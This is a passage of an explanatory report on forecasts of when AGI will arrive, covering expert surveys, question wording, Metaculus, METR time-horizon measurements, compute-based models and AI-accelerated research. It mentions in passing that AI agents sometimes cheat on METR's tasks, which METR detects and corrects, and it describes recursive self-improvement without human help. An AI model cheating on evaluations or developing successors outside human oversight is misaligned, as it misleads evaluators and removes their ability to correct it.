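Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found much the same pattern in the real answers about full automation. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two camps, one close to zero and the other close to certainty. The sceptical camp strongly affects the later part of the forecast, and with the original method the average does not reach 80% until 2843.

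Adamczewski also found that the fitted curves sometimes misrepresent people's answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Using more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast, and how the researchers asked their questions had a much larger effect.

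### How the wording moves the date

The even-odds dates for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, but the two questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

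Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. The later date is arguably the more considered one, since HLMI also includes the hardest task, but respondents asked about HLMI had no such reminder. However, the jobs that respondents named cast some doubt on their judgment. The largest group of answers fell under "computer and mathematical" occupations, ahead of science, healthcare and management, yet three years later programming and mathematics were among the things AI did best.

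Grace and colleagues also tested a subtler change. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other half how likely the event was to happen within a given number of years. The table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting.

| Event | Median answer when asked for years | Median answer when asked for probabilities |
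|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

The median respondent gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 20 years in one version and within 40 in the other. The gap was similar when Grace and colleagues combined the answers into curves, which reached even odds after 17 years (about 2040) in the first version and 34 years (about 2057) in the second.

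The two effects of wording can also add up. In the same month, researchers from the same conferences answered nearly the same question about machines overtaking people. The median respondent who was asked for a number of years gave a 90% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2073, fifty years after the survey. The median respondent who was asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance that machines could do every job by that year.

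It is not clear why asking for probabilities gives later dates. One plausible reason is that people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% tend to assume the event will happen, while people given a list of fairly near dates are inclined to answer "probably not by then". Other surveys have found larger effects from wording. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

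The average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate if some are too high and others too low. But if a question's wording pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, the average will be distorted however many people reply. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, which made its average more precise but did not reduce this distortion.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date without asking for one. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. Most respondents said progress had sped up during their careers, so the date might be earlier. But this estimate is for a typical area of AI, such as speech recognition, and HLMI can't arrive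 until the slowest area reaches human level.

### The date that people quote

The 2023 survey has two headline results, which makes it easy for writers to report only the more convenient one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the 2047 date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation.

Adamczewski thinks it would be better to treat the two questions as versions of one and combine the answers with equal weight. He also uses the median expert's probability for each year instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is confident that published results should show how much experts disagree, but much less confident that the median is better than the average. The median gives later dates than the average for the near future and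 earlier dates for the far future.

Experts disagree widely about the date. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. They seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

### Has anyone repeated the survey?

The 2023 survey is now three years old. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), AlexChalk asked for more recent results, and Grace replied in July 2025 that those of a 2024 edition "should be out soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, and the 2024 results had apparently not appeared by December.

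Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance may have changed since 2023. That year, when Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress would make people most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, and neither question was about when AGI will arrive.

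Smaller surveys have produced much earlier dates, but from a different kind of respondent. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one that ran from the end of November 2024 to January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. It describes the typical respondent, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional worried about catastrophe. The respondents may turn out to be right, but most of them came from a community that already expected AGI soon, so their answers are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

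### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Its experts include computer scientists, people who work at AI companies, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. It surveys them roughly once a month.

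Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether they have changed their minds. Grace and her colleagues, who contact new authors each time, have to check whether a shift comes from new opinions or new respondents. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

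The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms very good professionals in every desk occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

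Many people will read this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the median year only if AGI comes this century. To find the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by the 80% chance that it comes at all:

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
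| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057 or 2058 if the chance rises steadily between those years.

This calculation is only approximate, because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first expert is almost sure that AGI will come, probably in the 2030s, and gives a 90% chance by 2050. The second gives an 80% chance this century but expects it around 2060, and gives 30% by 2050. The third gives a 40% chance this century, with 2050 as the median year, which implies 20% by then. The panel's median chance of AGI this century is 80% and its median year is 2050, so multiplying 80% by one half gives 40% by 2050,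 but the median of the three experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 30%. Measuring the error for the real panel would require the individual answers.

The institute's post also gives two versions of the definition. The full version, in the main text, compares the system with 90th-percentile professionals and limits its cost. A footnote describes a commercial system that beats the best people at "the vast majority" of desk tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance, but it could leave out whole occupations and has no cost limit. The panelists presumably answered the full version, but the dates when systems first meet each version could easily be several years apart.

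### An easier target with a later date

The panel's overall even-odds date is about ten years later than 2047, even though its definition looks easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress, which is another reason to expect an earlier date.

Part of the difference may come from who answered, since economists and policy researchers may well be more cautious about AI than the people who build it. The method of combining the answers also differs, and so does the test, because the panel is forecasting when it will itself decide that a system meets the definition. If a system met the definition in 2045 but the panelists argued about it until 2048, the right answer would be 2048. The gap is well within the range that wording alone produced in 2023,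 so it doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical since then.

The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. On Silver's scale, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, yet the median expert gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, and AI could transform the world before it could do every desk job. But if experts expect AI to do so, the date of AGI matters less than people on either side of the argument suppose.

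### Votes reported as probabilities

The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), misdescribed one of its most quotable results. The institute had written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. The experts' average figure for this scenario was 23%, which the report and its announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*, both presented as the chance that it would happen.

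The institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities that the scenarios will occur. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

A pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the consequences. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were not. If this expert puts the chance of rapid progress at p, the average vote to expect is

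expected vote = 0.90 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

If an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the expected vote is 34%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. An expert with a different opinion of the panel's judgement could also answer 23% while believing that rapid progress was more or less likely than that.

Most respondents probably did not do this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. At least one superforecaster later said he had given his probability instead. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% cannot be converted into a reliable estimate.

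Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, noticed the problem, and titotal took it up. The institute then corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panelists' votes and check who forecast them well. They also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepts that it concerned one question out of 18. He proposes asking people directly for their own probability and then adding a question that can be scored.

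Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard considers very unlikely. The survey had no option for less progress. Respondents who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, but reading three ambitious scenarios may lead people to think of the middle one as normal.

Respondents to the 2026 AGI question estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids the main error. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. This probably matters little for the 80% figure, since the panel would have decades to recognise a system that could do every desk job, but it matters more for the date.

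### Answers from before the autumn

All of these surveys predate the results of autumn 2026. When the panel answered in April and May, OpenAI had not released GPT-6 Astra or announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open. Before the survey closed, scores on one benchmark of software tasks had already reached the range the panel expected for the end of the year.

Forecasters publishing since then have mostly moved towards earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August the most bullish of them had given even odds of this before 2029. They are a small group who already expected fast progress, so their shift does not show what a broad panel would say. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone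 underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had also underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so.

AI progress on proofs and computer games will probably change the experts' date for HLMI substantially, since that date moved by 13 years after the arrival of a chatbot that could do very few jobs unaided. A sceptic could reasonably argue that such progress should not change the date by much, because the panel's definition also covers teachers, managers and social workers.

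Until a newer survey appears, anyone citing expert opinion should at least avoid reducing it to a single year. Adamczewski recommends giving two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For the panel's narrower definition, the equivalent is roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Someone who believes AGI is decades away can fairly say that the typical expert agreed in the spring of 2026. But the same expert gave AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years, which is far too high to treat a distant date as settled.

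## What do forecasters and measured trends say about the date?

People who build forecasting models or extend measured trends mostly expect AGI sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Some of these forecasters revise their dates every few months, and their definitions of AGI vary as much as those in the surveys.

### The Metaculus crowd

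Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into one running forecast. Its best-known question about AGI has attracted nearly 2,000 of them. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It can exchange text, images and sound with expert judges for two hours without their being able to tell it from a person.
- Given suitable robot hands and written instructions, it can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari.
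- It averages at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects and scores at least 75% in each.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In 2020 the forecasters' median estimate put general AI about 50 years away. By February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than in the forecasts from a year before, so the forecasters had become a little more cautious even as AI products improved quickly.

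80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thinks the definition is both too strict and too lax. A system that did every desk job superbly would fail if it couldn't build the car, while one that met all four conditions could still be unable to do most remote work, because none of them tests long projects or new scientific ideas. Today's leading models would probably pass the exam and the programming test, so the date may depend largely on robotics.

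Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record and a closer interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

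### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029.

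The group forecasts several milestones, which journalists have often confused. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher would similarly replace the company's human researchers. A "top-expert-dominating" AI beats the best people at virtually all mental work and is the closest of the three to AGI.

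| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| Before the April 2026 revision | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |
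| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's spring dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and his colleague Eli Lifland's come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

In early 2026 some press reports said that the group now expected AGI in 2034, while later ones said 2028. The 2028 date is Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder. The 2034 date was for superintelligence. It apparently came from the group's forecasting model under Lifland's more cautious settings, which the group's website then showed by default, and it fits his forecast of an automated coder in early 2032. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. They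 made Kokotajlo's settings the default to reduce confusion.

The group has also compared its scenario with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

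Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly in August. They made a much larger change in November, based mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). They assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

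In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) retreats from an earlier post in which he largely confirmed METR's findings. He now thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research, not what would follow. People who think AGI is distant usually doubt that an AI that excels at AI research could quickly master everything else, because it would need data from fields where collecting data is slow. Evidence from inside one AI company has little bearing on that doubt, so the forecast for the superhuman researcher is better supported than the one for top-expert-dominating AI.

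### How METR measures a time horizon

Until August, the AI Futures Project based its model mainly on a measurement by METR, an independent evaluator. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each AI by the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person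 takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated, corrects their scores, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

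Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 10 hours and k is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, an 80% chance for a task of two and a half hours and a 20% chance for one of 40 hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore two and a half hours, and its 99% horizon would be only six minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

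A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes long jobs that are easy to divide, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task.

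| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the test to include more long tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

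In November METR published a new set of tasks, some far longer. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about the 40 hours that Cotra had thought unlikely.

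### How soon would the trend reach eight hours?

On 8 May 2026 METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon would have to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours, a full working day. That would take about five and a half months if it doubles every four months, or nine and a half if it doubles every seven. METR's January revision gives more exact doubling times for the 50% horizon, which has grown at much the same rate as the 80% one.

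| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | End of January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Early November 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about the same threshold that spring. The median expert gave even odds of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half, so the eight-hour threshold was 2.4 doublings away. Reaching it only in mid-2030 would have required each doubling to take about 21 months, three times as long as the average since 2019. The experts were in effect predicting that the trend would slow sharply, and there was no sign of this in the data.

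By November the leading models had either passed the threshold or come close to it. They presumably succeed half the time on tasks that take a working week, which is a 50% horizon of 40 hours. In the spring the best 50% horizon was roughly eight times the best 80% horizon, and at that ratio their 80% horizon would be about five hours. At the current pace, five hours would become eight in two or three months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the leading models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks into time horizons and got a much higher estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. On either estimate, 2030 looks several years too late, and 2028 probably does too.

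### Tidy tasks and real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made his estimate to argue against it. He compared it with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI does their own staff's work. At 80% success, the estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

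Naam discusses the objection that part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. If 15% of real tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. For the imaginary agent with a ten-hour horizon, this cuts the 80% horizon from two and a half hours to under 40 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a 133-fold gap only if they made up almost exactly a fifth of all tasks, so most of the gap probably has other causes.

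METR's own results support Naam's general point. Its standard tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The November update included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed these additions and was not surprised that the models fell short.

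The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with its own employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, on real tasks. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff.

The usual answer is that AI is behind in other kinds of work but is improving in a similar way to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through the screen. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several powers of ten. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. This answer is good for work that somebody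 can measure and practise, but much weaker for judgement, which is harder to score.

### How reliable are the measurements?

The longest tasks matter most for measuring recent models, and METR has few of them. In the January version, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed them. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

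In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

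A forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the lengths of the horizons. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the trend is only 1.2 doublings behind where it seems to be, and at four months per doubling the forecast is off by about five months. The doubling time could also be biased. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster, and the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

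A statistician's analysis raises a different problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look more impressive than it was. It does not explain the later progress, because o3's horizon was already two hours. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose sixfold in under ten months, doubling every 3.8 months.

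### Will the curve bend?

One early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gave a specific reason to expect this exponential trend to slow. Much of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, which at first used a tiny share of developers' computing power. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount twentyfold without buying more chips, but a company that already spends 50% can at most double it. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November figures showed no slowdown yet, and the post's median forecast was only three years until AGI.

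METR reports that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It has not fitted a curve that levels off, because such a curve looks exponential until it starts to flatten, and small differences in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. The data so far cannot show whether growth will stop in 2027 or 2040.

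A long-range forecast changes a great deal if the trend speeds up or slows down slightly. Suppose models can do tasks that take one working week in November 2026, and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring them to tasks that take about twenty working years.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 10% less time | 26 months | January 2029 |
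| Takes the same time | 40 months | March 2030 |
| Takes 10% more time | 64 months | March 2032 |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one such setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and calls this sensitivity excessive. METR's own model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with the other model's 33, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

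### Eight hours of coding is not a job

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to it. In August, Lifland and his colleagues said they did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder for outsiders to measure.

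METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work. The people it times have never seen the task, so they resemble freelancers or employees in their first week. An employee who knows the project might finish the same task in a fraction of the time. Most jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score.

Anyone who uses METR's trend to argue that AGI will arrive by 2030 must therefore also assume that progress in checkable work will carry over to other work, and that long enough tasks eventually amount to a job. METR itself, in the title of its November update, is cautious about how much its tests can show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Sceptics' predictions that progress on long software tasks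 would soon stall have held up poorly, but there is still a reasonable case for doubting the two assumptions.

### Models based on computing power

An older method starts from hardware rather than tasks. Sarma and colleagues name two influential examples, Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020 and Tom Davidson's model of 2023. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the brain as a guide. A low estimate was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. A very high one was all the computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41. She then projected how much computation a rich developer could afford each year as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and training methods became more efficient. The forecast is the date when that amount reaches the amount required. Her median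 was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 two years later.

If the required amount stays fixed, the waiting time is

years = log(computation needed ÷ largest amount used so far) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a developer would need 4.6 years to reach 1,000 times today's largest amount, and 9.2 years to reach a million times. A thousandfold error in the estimate of what AGI needs would therefore shift the date by less than five years if growth stayed this fast. If budgets stopped rising and growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the thousandfold increase would take 17 years.

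These models predict when enough computing power will be affordable, and they assume that developers will by then know how to use it. They account for better methods only by assuming that a given result takes less computation each year, which does not cover an ability that no existing method can produce, however much computation it uses. If Ilya Sutskever is right that today's systems lack a human-like way of learning, the computing power could be available years before anyone discovers how to provide one. That discovery could also come early and require far less computation than a brain-based estimate suggests, in which case the models' dates would be too late.

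Supporters reply that cheaper computation helps AI researchers find ideas, because they do so largely by running experiments and can afford to run more. This is a good reason to expect useful ideas to come faster, but nobody can use it to predict when a particular idea will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the central estimates for the arrival of general AI from compute-based models and prediction markets were in the 2030s. They consider the trends in computing power more trustworthy than the predicted dates, and they want independent researchers to test the models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested.

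## Could AI that does AI research shorten the wait?

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI assume that research will continue at its past pace, but people did nearly all of that past research. If AI takes over much of the work, progress will be faster than before, and the forecast dates will be too late. This argument is the main challenge to the view that general AI is decades away, because it holds even if forecasters have measured every trend correctly. It also applies to abilities that today's models may lack. If human researchers would need twenty years to find a better way for machines to learn, a research effort four times as fast might find one in five years.

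Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an end point called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company writes, and does not consider the outcome inevitable. But AI could shorten the wait for AGI long before then by helping human researchers work faster.

### The loop and its slowest step

Researchers already use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. This helps them build better models sooner, which then speed up research even more. How far this feedback loop goes depends largely on the work that AI does not speed up.

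Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes eight days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 28 days and goes 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only five times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share accelerated ÷ its own speed-up)

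Making AI even faster at what it already does soon stops helping much. If AI does the same 80% of the work at 100 times human speed, the project goes 4.8 times faster. Getting AI to do half of the remaining work matters more in the long run, because it raises the maximum speedup from five times to ten.

The table applies this to six generations of an imaginary model. People alone would need 12 months to build the first, and each new generation doubles the speed at which AI does its part of the work.

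| Generation | AI's speed, compared with people | Months if AI does all the work | Months if people still do a fifth | Months if people do a fifth and each generation needs 50% more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2× | 6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 4× | 3 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 8× | 1.5 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 16× | 0.8 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 32× | 0.4 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Total | | 2 years | 2.8 years | 6.8 years |

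When AI does everything, each generation takes half as long as the one before, so any number of generations would fit into 24 months. This is the simplest version of an intelligence explosion. If people still do a fifth of the work, no generation can take less than 2.4 months, which prevents the explosion but adds less than a year to the total for six generations. The last column also assumes that researchers find the easy ideas first. From the fourth generation on, the work grows faster than the AI's help. Even so, people alone would have needed almost 21 years for the same six generations.

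A bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion and still allow a large speed-up. Nobody knows how much of the work stays unchanged in practice. As a start, Epoch AI has divided a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research this represents, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model,

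research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

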